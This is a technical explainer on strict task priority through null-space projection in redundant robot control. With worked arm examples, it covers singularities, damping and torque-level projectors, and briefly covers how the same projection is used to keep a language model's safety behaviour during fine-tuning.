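# Strict priority of safety constraints over task learning through null-space methods

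## What do strict priority and null space mean?

Null-space methods let a system pursue a second objective only through changes that leave a first, more important objective as it was. Engineers developed them to control robot arms that have more joints than a job needs. Machine-learning researchers now use the same algebra on neural networks, for example to train a language model on a new subject without weakening its refusal of harmful requests. Strict priority is a ranking of outcomes by preference. One way to respect that ranking is to stay inside the null space, a set of changes defined by linear algebra. This method is accurate as long as the changes are small.

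### Three ways to put safety above a task

Suppose a warehouse robot can take one of three routes, and its owner has scored each one for safety and for task performance, which here means speed.

| Route | Safety | Speed | 0.6 × safety + 0.4 × speed | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | Strict priority |
| Quiet aisle | 9 | 5 | 7.4 | Threshold: fastest route with safety of at least 8 |
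| Busy floor | 6 | 10 | 7.6 | Weighted sum |

Under strict priority, no gain on a lower objective can justify any loss on a higher one. The corridor therefore ranks above the aisle, and would still do so if the aisle scored 9.99 for safety and ten for speed. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic, because a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words that share the first. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (Du, Zhou and Schoellig, 2026) uses it to control a robot arm on a mobile base. The paper defines the order for lists of errors, where lower is better. The list with the smaller number at the first position where two lists differ ranks ahead, whatever comes after it. The usual way to find the best option is to optimise the first objective alone, hold its value fixed, optimise the second among the options that remain, and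 continue down the list. If only one option attains the best first score, the lower objectives have no influence.

Under the weighted sum, the robot crosses the busy floor even though safety has the larger weight. This is soft priority, in which a large enough gain in speed outweighs the loss of safety. If the owner raises the weight on safety above 0.75, the corridor scores highest. For any fixed, finite list of options, some set of weights reproduces the strict order, but those weights depend on the list and on the scales. With weights of 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for speed, one point of safety is still worth nine points of speed, so if speed scores could go above ten, a route with 9 for safety and 12 for speed would beat the corridor.

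Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2022) give the same warning for robots that learn from rewards in *Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition*. A robot trained with a weight of 0.9 on avoiding an obstacle and 0.1 on reaching a goal may still drive into the obstacle if the reward for the goal is large enough. Weights make most sense when the objectives share a unit such as money. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) point out in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that weights are much harder to choose when the objectives are money, time and carbon emissions.

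The threshold rule picks the quiet aisle. Any safety score of 8 or more counts as good enough, so the robot gives up a point of safety for three points of speed, and would do so even for a tenth of a point. Several different rules are called threshold rules, and they can choose differently when no option is good enough. Suppose the corridor and the aisle both close, leaving only the busy floor and a ramp that scores 7 for safety and 1 for speed.

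- A plain constraint, "safety of at least 8", now has no solution.
- The thresholded lexicographic order that Tercan and Prabhu study clips each score at its threshold before comparing. Below 8, more safety still comes first, and the robot takes the ramp.
- A slack rule measures its tolerance from the best available score. With a slack of one point the best safety score is 7, the busy floor's 6 is close enough, and the robot takes the busy floor.

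For a journey, the threshold would be "within 30 minutes" and the slack "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could".

Strict priority and a constraint are different problems, even though both put safety first in some sense. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), which describes training agents on several rewards in strict order, calls the two problems "qualitatively different" and notes that they generally lead to different behaviour. Setting a constraint, unlike setting a strict order, requires some idea beforehand of how much safety the environment allows.

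### Jacobian, null space and projector

Under strict priority, the second objective is used only to choose among options that tie for best on the first. A tie among three routes would be luck, but ties are normal for an arm with spare joints. For example, you can keep your palm flat on a table and still move your elbow. De Luca's *Robots with kinematic redundancy* calls such a movement self-motion. A robot is redundant for a task when it has more degrees of freedom than the task needs, so redundancy depends on the task as well as the robot. An arm with three joints that moves in a plane is redundant for placing its hand at a point, which takes two numbers. It is no longer redundant if the hand must also point in a given direction, because that takes a third.

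A smaller arm is enough to show the algebra. It moves in a vertical plane and has two links, each one metre long, at angles θ₁ and θ₂ above the horizontal. The hand holds a brush against a wall. The brush may slide up or down but must not come off, so the quantity to protect is the horizontal distance from shoulder to hand:

x = cos θ₁ + cos θ₂

If the first link is at about 36.9 degrees and the second at about 53.1, their cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, and the wall is 1.4 metres away.

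The **Jacobian** J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the task quantities with respect to the joints, with one row per quantity and one column per joint. Here it has one row, and since the derivative of cosine is minus sine, J = (−0.6, −0.8). Raising the first link by 0.01 radians moves the hand back by about 6 millimetres, and raising the second by the same amount moves it back by about 8 millimetres.

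The **null space** of J is the set of changes that J maps to zero. In the example, these changes satisfy 0.6 Δθ₁ + 0.8 Δθ₂ = 0, so they are all the multiples of (4, −3). If θ₁ increases by 4 units, θ₂ must decrease by 3.

The **pseudoinverse** J⁺ maps a desired change in the task to the smallest joint change that achieves it. If no joint change achieves it, J⁺ gives the smallest of those that come closest. When the rows of J are independent, J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹. With these angles JJᵀ = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so J⁺ is J written as a column. If the hand has to reach one centimetre further, the pseudoinverse gives a joint change of (−0.006, −0.008) radians, which has length 0.01. Lowering the first link alone would also work, but it would require a rotation of 0.0167 radians.

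The **projector** is P = I − J⁺J, where I is the identity matrix. The product J⁺J extracts the part of a proposed change that affects the task, and subtracting it leaves the part that does not. For this arm, P has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36).

Now give the arm a second task: lift the elbow clear of a box, by raising the first link 0.1 radians, a little under 6 degrees. The proposed change is (0.1, 0). Multiplying it by P gives (0.064, −0.048). The first link rises by less than the second task asked for, and the second link drops to compensate. The check is one line:

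J × (0.064, −0.048) = −0.0384 + 0.0384 = 0

So the distance to the wall stays fixed only to first order, because a cosine is a curve and J describes only its slope. Putting the new angles back into the formula for x gives 1.3977 metres, which means the brush has come 2.3 millimetres off the wall. Without the projection, it would have come off by 64 millimetres. The leftover error grows with the square of the step, so a step one tenth as long cuts the projected drift to about a hundredth, or 0.023 millimetres. The projection also limits progress on the second task, so the elbow rises 5 centimetres instead of nearly 8.

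Jia, in *Tutorial on Robotic Manipulator Control*, writes the general solution in one formula, with dots for velocities:

θ̇ = J⁺ẋ + (I − J⁺J)ω

The first term carries out the first task, and ω can be any joint velocity, because the projector removes any part of it that would disturb that task. The formula uses velocities because the map from joints to task is linear for velocities but may be nonlinear for positions (Wittmann, Hornung and colleagues, 2023, *Energy-Aware Hierarchical Control of Joint Velocities*). A real controller moves in finite steps, so some drift always remains. De Luca, in the second part of *Robots with kinematic redundancy*, adds a feedback loop that measures the task error and corrects it.

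Strict priority leaves the second objective only the freedom that the first does not use, and sometimes there is none. If the brush also had to stay at a fixed height, J would have two independent rows, the null space would contain only the zero change, and P would be a matrix of zeros. P would then reduce the request to lift the elbow to zero. Likewise, when the first objective in the lexicographic search has a single best option, the second has no effect on the choice.

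### Gradients and fine-tuning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. The **gradient** of the loss is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each weight, so it is the Jacobian of a task with a single output. Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient, computes the new gradient, and repeats. **Fine-tuning** continues this process from an already trained model, using examples of a new task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product BA to W.

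Both kinds of fine-tuning can damage what a model learned earlier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, stress that a language model's safety behaviour can degrade even when all the new examples are harmless. The loss for arithmetic problems, for example, doesn't measure how the model responds to harmful requests, so a training step that improves its arithmetic can also change its refusals. They formulate the remedy as minimising the loss on the new task, subject to the constraint that the model's responses to harmful prompts shift by no more than a tolerance ε.

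When ε is above zero, this is a threshold rule as the table defines it. Setting ε to zero does not quite make it strict priority, because that forbids every change in those responses, including improvements, while strict priority forbids only losses. Null-space projection also blocks improvements. It would stop the arm from pressing the brush harder against the wall, just as it stops the brush from coming away.

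### Three places to project

In a robot, the projector acts on the motion command. Wittmann and colleagues use it to remove any part of a lower-priority command that would affect the higher-priority task. Their robots need a new command a thousand times a second, and J changes as the joints move, so the controller keeps recomputing the projection. It applies the projection in each state separately, protecting the higher-priority task at that moment without regard to later consequences, so the lower-priority task can get stuck permanently. Rietz and colleagues describe a robot that heads straight for its goal, enters a U-shaped obstacle on the way and stops safely inside it without reaching the goal.

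A second place to apply the constraint is the action of a learning agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and gradually forms a policy, a rule that turns the current situation into an action. A safety filter can change that action before the agent carries it out. In the version that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses, the filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. This kind of projection differs from null-space projection. If the safe limit is 2 metres per second, the filter reduces a proposed 3 to 2 and leaves a proposed 1 unchanged, while a null-space projector removes the forbidden component of every change, large or small, in either direction.

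The third place is the weight update of a neural network. Zhang and colleagues feed a model harmful prompts and record the inputs X that reach each layer. From these they build a projector P with PX = 0 and restrict the layer's update to the form BAP. Whatever values B and A take during fine-tuning, BAPX = 0, so the layer's output for the recorded inputs doesn't change. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) projects the training gradient so that its product with a matrix K is zero, but there K represents the model's general capabilities and the training is for safety. *DNAlign* (2026) applies projection to control signals that steer the text as a model generates it.

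A guarantee in one of these places does not automatically carry over to another. The clearest measurements of this come from filtered actions. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained policies to fly a simulated quadrotor drone in a figure of eight, with a filter that corrected unsafe commands and a penalty for needing correction. With the filter on, the drone broke no constraints in the final tests, and one set of policies earned an average return of 214.1 out of a possible 250. With the filter off, the same policies averaged 31.2. When the penalty was ten times heavier, the average return was 210.7 with or without the filter, and there were fewer violations. But every set of policies tested without the filter still violated the constraints, including those that flew well, so the guarantee depended on keeping the filter on.

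*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained without information about the safety filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints, provided the same filter stays in place at runtime. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical. A guarantee about the finished policy does not necessarily cover training. The algorithms of Skalse and colleagues eventually converge on a safe policy but do not guarantee safety while the agent is still learning.

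The gap is wider for weight updates, because a layer's response to its inputs is further removed from what happens in the world. The condition PX = 0 fixes that response only for the inputs in X. A harmful prompt that nobody recorded can produce inputs with components outside the span of X, and the update can change the layer's response to those components. If the model controls a robot or a piece of software, keeping its responses to a list of prompts unchanged doesn't limit its actions in situations outside the list, so limiting those actions requires checking them directly.

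## How does a robot do a second task without disturbing the first?

The arm with the brush could have lifted its elbow further. The projector reduced the requested 0.1 radians for the first link to 0.064, but turning the two links by (0.1, −0.075) would have raised the first link by the full amount and still kept the brush on the wall, to first order. Between 1977 and 1991, roboticists worked out how to find such motions, which plain projection misses, and how to do the same for a list of tasks. They also found that the projector has to change when the controller commands torques instead of velocities.

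### From a cost to a second task

Moe, Antonelli and colleagues (2016), in *Set-Based Tasks within the Singularity-Robust Multiple Task-Priority Inverse Kinematics Framework*, trace the method to two earlier papers. Whitney recognised in 1969 that the pseudoinverse could turn a desired hand motion into joint motions. Liégeois in 1977 used the null-space projector to pursue a second objective with whatever freedom remained. The second objective was a cost H that depends on the joint angles, and the projector acts on the direction in which H falls fastest:

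θ̇ = J⁺ẋ − k(I − J⁺J)∇H

The number k sets how strongly the arm moves to lower the cost H. *Kinematically Redundant Manipulators*, by Chiaverini, Oriolo and Walker, gives a typical H, which adds up the squared distance of each joint from the middle of its range. Lowering it moves the joints away from their end stops while the hand follows its path. They compare the formula to the projected gradient method of constrained optimisation. Of the robot formulas, it looks most like safe fine-tuning, with a training loss in place of H and a protected behaviour in place of the hand.

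A cost function gives only a direction of improvement, whereas "move the elbow away from that box at five centimetres a second" is a task with its own Jacobian and target velocity. Hanafusa, Yoshikawa and Nakamura published a formula for two such tasks in 1981. Maciejewski and Klein derived the same equation in *Obstacle Avoidance for Kinematically Redundant Manipulators in Dynamically Varying Environments* (1985) and credited them. The general scheme, given by Nakamura, Hanafusa and Yoshikawa in *Task-Priority Based Redundancy Control of Robot Manipulators* (1987), is to divide a job into subtasks, rank them, and carry out each lower one with the redundancy that the higher ones leave. The 1987 abstract introduces task priority as a new concept, though Robogaku, a Japanese site on the history of robotics, lists a 1983 paper by the same three men with "Tasks with Priority" in its title.

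### The two-task formula

Call the important task 1 and the other task 2, each with its own Jacobian and desired velocity. Every joint velocity that carries out task 1 exactly has the form of Jia's general solution, now with subscripts:

θ̇ = J₁⁺ẋ₁ + N₁ω, with N₁ = I − J₁⁺J₁

The velocity ω is still free, and task 2 requires J₂θ̇ = ẋ₂. Substituting the first equation into this requirement gives a condition on ω:

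J₂N₁ω = ẋ₂ − J₂J₁⁺ẋ₁

The pseudoinverse of J₂N₁ solves it, or comes as close as possible. Putting that ω back into the first equation produces N₁(J₂N₁)⁺ in front of the bracket, and the leading N₁ turns out to be unnecessary. A pseudoinverse only ever returns combinations of the rows of its matrix. The rows of J₂N₁ already lie in the null space of J₁, so projecting them again changes nothing. What remains is

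θ̇ = J₁⁺ẋ₁ + (J₂N₁)⁺(ẋ₂ − J₂J₁⁺ẋ₁)

Maciejewski and Klein interpret each term physically. J₁⁺ẋ₁ is the smallest joint velocity that achieves task 1. The bracket is the motion still required for task 2 after subtracting J₂J₁⁺ẋ₁, the motion that task 1 already causes in task 2's quantity. J₂N₁ describes how far the arm can move that quantity without moving the hand, and its pseudoinverse converts the remaining required motion into joint velocities.

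For the two-link arm with the brush, J₁ = (−0.6, −0.8). If task 2 is to raise the first link at 0.1 radians per second, then J₂ = (1, 0), and J₂N₁ is the first row of N₁, (0.64, −0.48). Dividing this row by its squared length, 0.64, gives the pseudoinverse, (1, −0.75) written as a column. If the hand stays still, the joint velocity is therefore (0.1, −0.075), which plain projection did not produce.

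Now suppose the wall is receding at one centimetre per second and the brush has to follow it.

- Task 1 alone needs J₁⁺ẋ₁ = (−0.006, −0.008) radians per second.
- This lowers the first link at 0.006, so task 2 still needs 0.1 + 0.006 = 0.106.
- Multiplying by (1, −0.75) gives (0.106, −0.0795).
- The sum is (0.1, −0.0875).

The first link rises at exactly 0.1, and the hand moves forward at −0.06 + 0.07 = 0.01 metres per second, so the arm does both tasks in full.

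When the robot cannot do both tasks, the formula returns the motion that comes closest to task 2 among those that do task 1 exactly. This solves the lexicographic search in closed form for a single instant, with squared error as the score. Maciejewski and Klein considered the simpler method of stacking the two equations and applying one pseudoinverse, but they wanted to keep the hand's motion exact. A pseudoinverse of the stack minimises the total squared error, so it would let the hand stray a little if that reduced the obstacle task's error enough, which is soft priority with equal weights.

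Some controllers instead use N₁J₂⁺ẋ₂ as the second term. Moe and colleagues do this, following a 1997 paper by Chiaverini. This plain projection protects task 1 just as strictly but performs task 2 more slowly, delivering 64% of the requested speed in the example. Its advantage is that J₂⁺ stays moderate when the tasks conflict and J₂N₁ is close to losing rank, whereas (J₂N₁)⁺ can become very large.

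Maciejewski and Klein tested their version in simulation. At each moment, the program found the point on the arm nearest to an obstacle and commanded that point to move directly away from it. A seven-joint arm moving in a plane avoided a moving triangle this way while its hand stayed on the prescribed path. A nine-joint arm spray-painted a car door while keeping its inner links off the metal.

In these simulations, following the hand's path took priority over avoiding collisions. According to the paper, some tasks bring the arm arbitrarily close to the obstacle even in its best posture. To protect against this, a rule outside the hierarchy suspended the task and stopped the arm within a set "task abort distance". The algebra does not require this ranking, and Moe and colleagues suggest that safety may deserve priority over the hand's path where people share the workspace.

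### More than two tasks

*Improving Redundancy Availability* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a mobile robot that serves drinks. The robot has nine degrees of freedom, and carrying the tray upright to its destination uses six. Avoiding furniture, people walking past and the robot's own body all compete for the remaining three, and a ranking of only two tasks does not determine which of these takes priority.

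Siciliano and Slotine extended the formula to any number of tasks in 1991. In De Luca's presentation, Pₖ is the projector onto the null space of the first k Jacobians stacked into one tall matrix. The recursion starts from θ̇₀ = 0 and P₀ = I, and takes the tasks in order:

θ̇ₖ = θ̇ₖ₋₁ + (JₖPₖ₋₁)⁺(ẋₖ − Jₖθ̇ₖ₋₁)

Each step has the same structure as the two-task formula. It takes the motion that the higher tasks have settled, works out what task k still lacks, and supplies that using only directions that none of the higher tasks can feel. Computing Pₖ from scratch would mean inverting an ever larger stack. Baerlocher and Boulic showed in 1998 that the controller can update it instead:

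Pₖ = Pₖ₋₁ − (JₖPₖ₋₁)⁺JₖPₖ₋₁

Projecting onto the null space of the whole stack is called augmented projection. Successive projection is a shortcut that gives each task its own projector, Nᵢ = I − Jᵢ⁺Jᵢ, and applies the projectors one after another, so task 3 moves the joints by N₁N₂J₃⁺ẋ₃. The two methods agree for task 2, which has only N₁ above it. They differ from task 3 down, where successive projection no longer guarantees strict priority.

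Adding a third link to the end of the arm shows the difference. The link is one metre long and level, with the wall now 2.4 metres away. Turning a level link moves its tip up or down, not sideways, so the third entry is zero in the Jacobian for the distance to the wall, J₁ = (−0.6, −0.8, 0). Task 2 is to hold the brush at its current height, with J₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 1). Task 3 is to raise the first link at 0.1 radians per second.

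| How the controller treats task 3 | First link (rad/s) | Hand towards wall (cm/s) | Hand upwards (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.100 | −6.0 | 8.0 |
| Successive, N₁N₂ | 0.055 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Successive, N₂N₁ | 0.055 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Augmented, plain projection | 0.059 | 0 | 0 |
| Augmented, recursive formula | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |

With N₁N₂, the brush slides down the wall at two centimetres a second, even though task 2 has priority over task 3. Reversing the order to N₂N₁ keeps the brush at its height but drives it into the wall.

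The leak comes from the last subtraction. N₂ first removes everything that would change the height. N₁ then removes what would change the distance, and it does so by subtracting a joint motion that itself changes the height. In symbols,

J₂N₁N₂ = J₂N₂ − J₂J₁⁺J₁N₂ = −J₂J₁⁺J₁N₂

since J₂N₂ is zero. The leftover vanishes if the rows of J₁ and J₂ are perpendicular, because then J₂J₁⁺ is zero too. Here J₂J₁ᵀ is −0.96, so they are far from it. Moe and colleagues make the same point in general form: the projector for the stack is not, in general, the product of the separate projectors.

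The stack has two independent rows and the arm has three joints, so only one direction of joint motion is left, along (0.8, −0.6, −0.28). The recursive formula scales this vector to (0.1, −0.075, −0.035), which raises the first link at full speed without disturbing the brush. A fourth task would add no motion, because P₃ is a matrix of zeros.

### Why the controller keeps recomputing

These zeros hold only to first order. If the two-link arm kept the command (0.1, −0.075) for one second, the brush would finish 5.6 millimetres off the wall.

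Recomputing the Jacobian more often shrinks the error. With ten updates in that second, the error is about 0.6 millimetres, and with a thousand it is about 0.006. Maciejewski and Klein's flat arm needed 47 milliseconds per cycle on a 1970s minicomputer. At that rate, the brush would drift by nearly 0.3 millimetres each second.

The error of six thousandths of a millimetre builds up because, with both links pointing forwards, every step errs away from the wall, whether the elbow is going up or down. An arm that raised and lowered its elbow at this speed for an eight-hour shift, with a thousand updates a second, would end up roughly 16 centimetres short of the wall.

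The cure is feedback. The controller compares where the hand should be, x₁ᵈ, with where it is, and adds a correction to the velocity it asks for:

ẋ₁ = ẋ₁ᵈ + K(x₁ᵈ − x₁)

The task error then obeys ė = −Ke and decays exponentially. With K at 10 per second, an error shrinks to about 37% of its size in a tenth of a second, and the brush settles less than a thousandth of a millimetre from its target instead of drifting away. Chiaverini and colleagues call this scheme closed-loop inverse kinematics. It also corrects errors unrelated to curvature. De Luca lists a wrong starting position and outside disturbances as sources of error, along with linearisation and discrete time steps. The correction preserves the task ranking because it is part of the velocity for task 1, and the velocities for lower-priority tasks still pass through the projector.

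Exponential decay requires J₁ to keep full rank and the joints to move at the commanded velocities, as Moe and colleagues state. In practice, the second condition calls for motor controllers faster than the loop that computes the commands. The controller usually calculates x₁ from the joint angles, so feedback cannot correct an error in the geometry used for that calculation. If the second link is a millimetre longer than the program assumes, the loop steers the hand to the wrong place without detecting an error.

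Feedback on the hand also does not determine the robot's posture. Albu-Schäffer and Sachtler (2023), in *Redundancy Resolution at Position Level*, point out that a robot can move its hand round a closed loop and return to the starting point with its joints at different angles. This happens because projection constrains velocities, and the joint angles that result from adding up those velocities depend on the route. Lower-priority tasks can partly hold the posture in place, but the posture they settle into may also depend on the route. Predicting the robot's joint angles therefore requires knowing the route it took as well as its task values.

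### When the commands are torques

Many robots take torques as commands, especially those that push on things. In 1987 Khatib set out the operational space formulation, in which the controller decides what force F should act at the hand and produces it with the joint torques J₁ᵀF. The formulation covers redundant arms, where a second torque τ₀ can use the spare freedom. Khatib, Quinlan and Williams (1997), in *Robot planning and control*, write the combination as

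τ = J₁ᵀF + N_τ τ₀, with N_τ = I − J₁ᵀJ̄ᵀ

Here J̄ is a generalised inverse of J₁, a matrix that satisfies J₁J̄ = I. The plain pseudoinverse is one example, and there are infinitely many others if the arm is redundant.

All of them give static consistency, which means that once the arm has come to rest, the second torque cannot be holding the hand away from its target. If we ignore gravity and contact, the torques at rest must add up to zero, so J₁ᵀF + N_τ τ₀ = 0. Multiplying this equation by J̄ᵀ turns the first term into F and removes the second, so F is zero. The controller commands zero force only when the hand is on target, so the hand must be on target.

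On the way to rest, things can go wrong. A torque becomes motion through the inertia of the arm, so from a standing start the acceleration of the joints is M⁻¹τ, where M is the inertia matrix. Dynamic consistency requires that the second torque never accelerate the hand at all:

J₁M⁻¹N_τ = 0

The plain pseudoinverse guarantees J₁N_τ = 0, which is a different condition. The inverse that does satisfy it weights the joints by inertia:

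J̄ = M⁻¹J₁ᵀ(J₁M⁻¹J₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Chang and Khatib (1995) note in *Manipulator Control at Kinematic Singularities*, citing a 1990 paper by Khatib, that it is the only one.

This example uses the two-link arm again, with weightless links, a one-kilogram mass at the elbow, another at the hand, and a separate motor turning each link from the base. At these angles, M has the rows (2, 0.96) and (0.96, 1). The desired torque for the second task is one newton metre on the first link and zero on the second.

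The plain projector turns (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48). Applied as a torque, this accelerates the hand towards the wall at 0.56 metres per second squared, although as a velocity it would not have moved the hand towards the wall.

The inertia-weighted projector gives torques of (1.14, 0.19). The links accelerate at 0.89 and −0.67 radians per second squared, in the 4 to −3 ratio required by the null space, so the hand stays still. The second torque is positive even though the second link swings down. When the first link accelerates upwards, inertia alone makes the second accelerate downwards at 0.96 times the first link's rate. Keeping the hand still requires a ratio of 0.75, so the second motor has to hold its link back, and a projector that ignores M can't account for this.

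Chang and Khatib simulated a planar three-joint arm that was supposed to hold its hand still while the rest of the arm swung back and forth. The swinging produced large forces at the hand and moved it when they used the plain pseudoinverse, but the hand stayed in position when they used the inertia-weighted inverse.

The choice of projector therefore depends on whether the robot takes velocity or torque commands. For velocity commands, any weighting works, because every weighted version of the projector gives zero hand velocity and the weights affect only how the joints share the motion. For torque commands, dynamic consistency allows only one weighting, and its accuracy depends on the robot's inertia model. If the example arm picks up a one-kilogram tool that its model leaves out, the torque (1.14, 0.19), which previously did not accelerate the hand, now accelerates it at about 0.06 metres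 per second squared. With the same tool, the plain projector's torque would accelerate the hand at 0.35 metres per second squared.

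## What happens when the tasks conflict?

The two-task velocity formula uses the pseudoinverse of J₂N₁, the matrix that describes how far the robot can move task 2's quantity without disturbing task 1. Near some postures, that pseudoinverse becomes so large that the formula gives joint speeds no motor can reach, even though the robot could easily do either task alone.

### Two kinds of singularity

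A **kinematic singularity** involves only one task. For the arm with the brush, J₁ = (−sin θ₁, −sin θ₂), whose entries are both zero when both links point straight at the wall. The arm is then fully stretched, and no joint motion can extend it further. The required joint velocities grow large even before the arm reaches that point. With both links one degree above the horizontal, moving the hand at one centimetre per second takes a joint velocity of 0.4 radians per second, forty times as much as at the original angles.

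An **algorithmic singularity** arises from a combination of tasks, when J₁ and J₂ each have full rank but J₂N₁ does not. Suppose the arm's second link is level while the first still slopes upwards. Then J₁ = (−sin θ₁, 0), so only the first link can move the brush towards the wall or away from it. If task 2 is to raise the first link, the arm can keep the brush at the same distance from the wall or raise the link, but not both.

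*Coordinated motion control of a wire arc additive manufacturing robotic system* (2025), which describes a robot that builds metal parts by welding, states that two tasks conflict when some nonzero combination of the rows of one Jacobian is also a combination of the rows of the other. Kim, Marani and colleagues point out in *All kinds of singularity avoidance in redundant manipulators for autonomous manipulation* that a loss of rank in J₂N₁ does not show which kind of singularity caused it. A controller has to examine J₂ separately to determine the kind.

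Algorithmic singularities are harder to foresee than kinematic ones. An engineer can map an arm's kinematic singularities in advance from its geometry, but a conflict between tasks also depends on which tasks rank higher and on the arm's posture at that moment. In *The hierarchical Newton's method for numerically stable prioritized dynamic control*, Pfeiffer, Escande and colleagues (2023) aim to let engineers who don't know this theory combine standard tasks safely, even if a sensor supplies a target outside the robot's reach.

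### Commands near a conflict

The problem appears even in a robot with two joints. Let J₁ = (1, 0) and J₂ = (cos a, sin a), where a is the angle between the two rows. Task 1 must stay at rest, and task 2 has a target speed of 1. Either task alone needs a joint speed of at most 1.

Keeping task 1 at rest means that joint 1 can't move, so only joint 2 can carry out task 2. Each unit of joint 2's speed contributes only sin a to task 2, because J₂N₁ = (0, sin a). For a unit request, the standard formula therefore commands a joint 2 speed of 1/sin a, which is about 9.6 at 6 degrees. Plain projection, N₁J₂⁺, commands sin a and achieves sin² a of the request, about 1% at the same angle.

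A third option is **damping**. Colomé and Torras compare many versions of it in *Closed-Loop Inverse Kinematics for Redundant Robots*. The basic one replaces 1/s with s/(s² + λ²), where s is a singular value of the matrix (here sin a) and λ sets the strength of the damping. The result is largest when s = λ, where it equals 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.1, the largest possible command is 5.

| Angle a | Standard formula: joint speed | Damped, λ = 0.1: joint speed (share of task 2 achieved) | Plain projection: joint speed (share of task 2 achieved) |
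|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 | 0.99 (99%) | 1.00 (100%) |
| 30° | 2.00 | 1.92 (96%) | 0.50 (25%) |
| 6° | 9.57 | 5.00 (52%) | 0.10 (1.1%) |
| 1° | 57.3 | 1.69 (3.0%) | 0.017 (0.03%) |
| 0.1° | 573 | 0.17 (0.03%) | 0.0017 (0.0003%) |
| 0° | 0 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

The standard formula carries out task 2 in full at every angle above zero. At exactly zero, J₂N₁ and its pseudoinverse are both zero matrices, so the command drops from a very large value to zero. If the arm continues past zero to −0.1 degrees, the command becomes −573.

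Such commands also endanger task 1, even though they lie in its null space, because the drift grows with the square of the step. A command of 9.6 can cause about ninety times the drift of a command of 1. Modelling errors also become serious. If the controller's model puts the angle at +1 degree when it is really −1, task 2 runs at the full requested speed in the wrong direction, and feedback drives it further from its target.

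*High-Precision RCM Motion for Ophthalmic Robotics via Hierarchical QP Control* (Tian, Namour et al., 2026) shows that the sine appears in larger problems too. Along any direction of task 2, the gain left after projection is the original gain times the sine of an angle between the tasks. For the brush arm in its original pose, this angle is 53.1 degrees. Its squared sine is 0.64, so plain projection delivered 64% of the requested speed.

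One robot holds a light inside a patient's eye. The instrument's shaft must always pass through its entry point in the eye, and its tip must reach a target, each to within 200 micrometres. The arm has six joints. Holding the shaft at the entry point uses two degrees of freedom and placing the tip uses three, leaving only rotation about the shaft free.

In simulation, some targets within reach made the tip oscillate. In the runs with the most jitter, the smallest singular value of J₂N₁ fell to between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, while the tip's own Jacobian stayed well conditioned. In the worst cases, the joint command reversed almost completely from one step to the next. The strict constraint on the shaft protects the eye, but it also makes such conflicts harder to escape. Tian and colleagues note that a looser tolerance can accommodate them by letting the shaft stray a little while the tip gets past.

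### Remedies that accept an error

At 6 degrees, (0, 9.57) is the only joint velocity that achieves both tasks. To use a smaller command in the same posture, a controller has to achieve less of task 2 or allow some error in task 1.

The controller can slow task 2 down. In *Intuitive Programming of Redundant Robots Leveraging Constraint-Based Techniques*, Fiore (2023) multiplies the requested task speed by a factor between 0 and 1 when the robot has no spare freedom left and would otherwise break a limit. If joint 2 in the example can't turn faster than 2, task 2 proceeds at 21% of the requested speed. For a task with several dimensions, this makes the motion slower but doesn't change its direction. At zero degrees, the factor would be zero, so task 2 would stop.

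With damping, the controller minimises the squared error of task 2 plus λ² times the squared joint speed, so it avoids motions that need high joint speeds but barely reduce the error. Task 1 still has strict priority over task 2, but the controller now trades some of task 2's accuracy for lower joint speeds.

The difficulty is choosing λ. Colomé and Torras give 10⁻³ as a usual value, but in the example that would allow a command of up to 500. A value of 0.1 caps the command at 5, yet it also leaves 4% of task 2 undone at 30 degrees, where the standard formula needs a joint speed of only 2. Many controllers therefore vary the damping. They set λ to zero while the smallest singular value s is above some threshold ε, and below the threshold they use

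λ² = (1 − (s/ε)²) λ²ₘₐₓ

With ε = 0.2 and λₘₐₓ = 0.1, the controller carries out task 2 exactly at 30 degrees and achieves 60% of it at 6 degrees. The controller can also damp only the direction in conflict, as the welding robot does. Near a singularity, the robot slows the alignment of its torch, which has some tolerance, and continues to follow the deposition path.

Flacco and De Luca (2014) warn in *A Reverse Priority approach to multi-task control of redundant robots* that damping can nevertheless harm the most important task. The two-task example does not show this, since the damped command still moves only joint 2. But suppose a third task requires joint 2 to move at speed 1, and the angle between the first two tasks is 6 degrees. Tasks 1 and 2 together determine the motion of both joints, so the exact projector for task 3 is the zero matrix. If the controller instead builds that projector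 from a damped pseudoinverse of the stack, with λ = 0.1, the third task moves the joints at (−0.034, 0.644). Task 1 then moves at −0.034 when it should be at rest.

*On Null Space Based Inverse Kinematics Techniques for Fleet Management*, by Mannucci, Caporale and Pallottino, describes this deformation and corrects it by damping only the inverse that produces the command and computing the projector from the undamped matrix. If task 1 itself is near a kinematic singularity, though, damping its inverse still causes an error in task 1.

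*Singularity-robust task-priority redundancy resolution for real-time kinematic control of robot manipulators* (Chiaverini, 1997) proposed plain projection, which needs no damping when tasks conflict because it never inverts J₂N₁. Successive projection extends to longer lists of tasks and also needs no damping for conflicts, although lower-priority tasks can disturb some higher-priority ones. A kinematic singularity in J₂ still needs damping.

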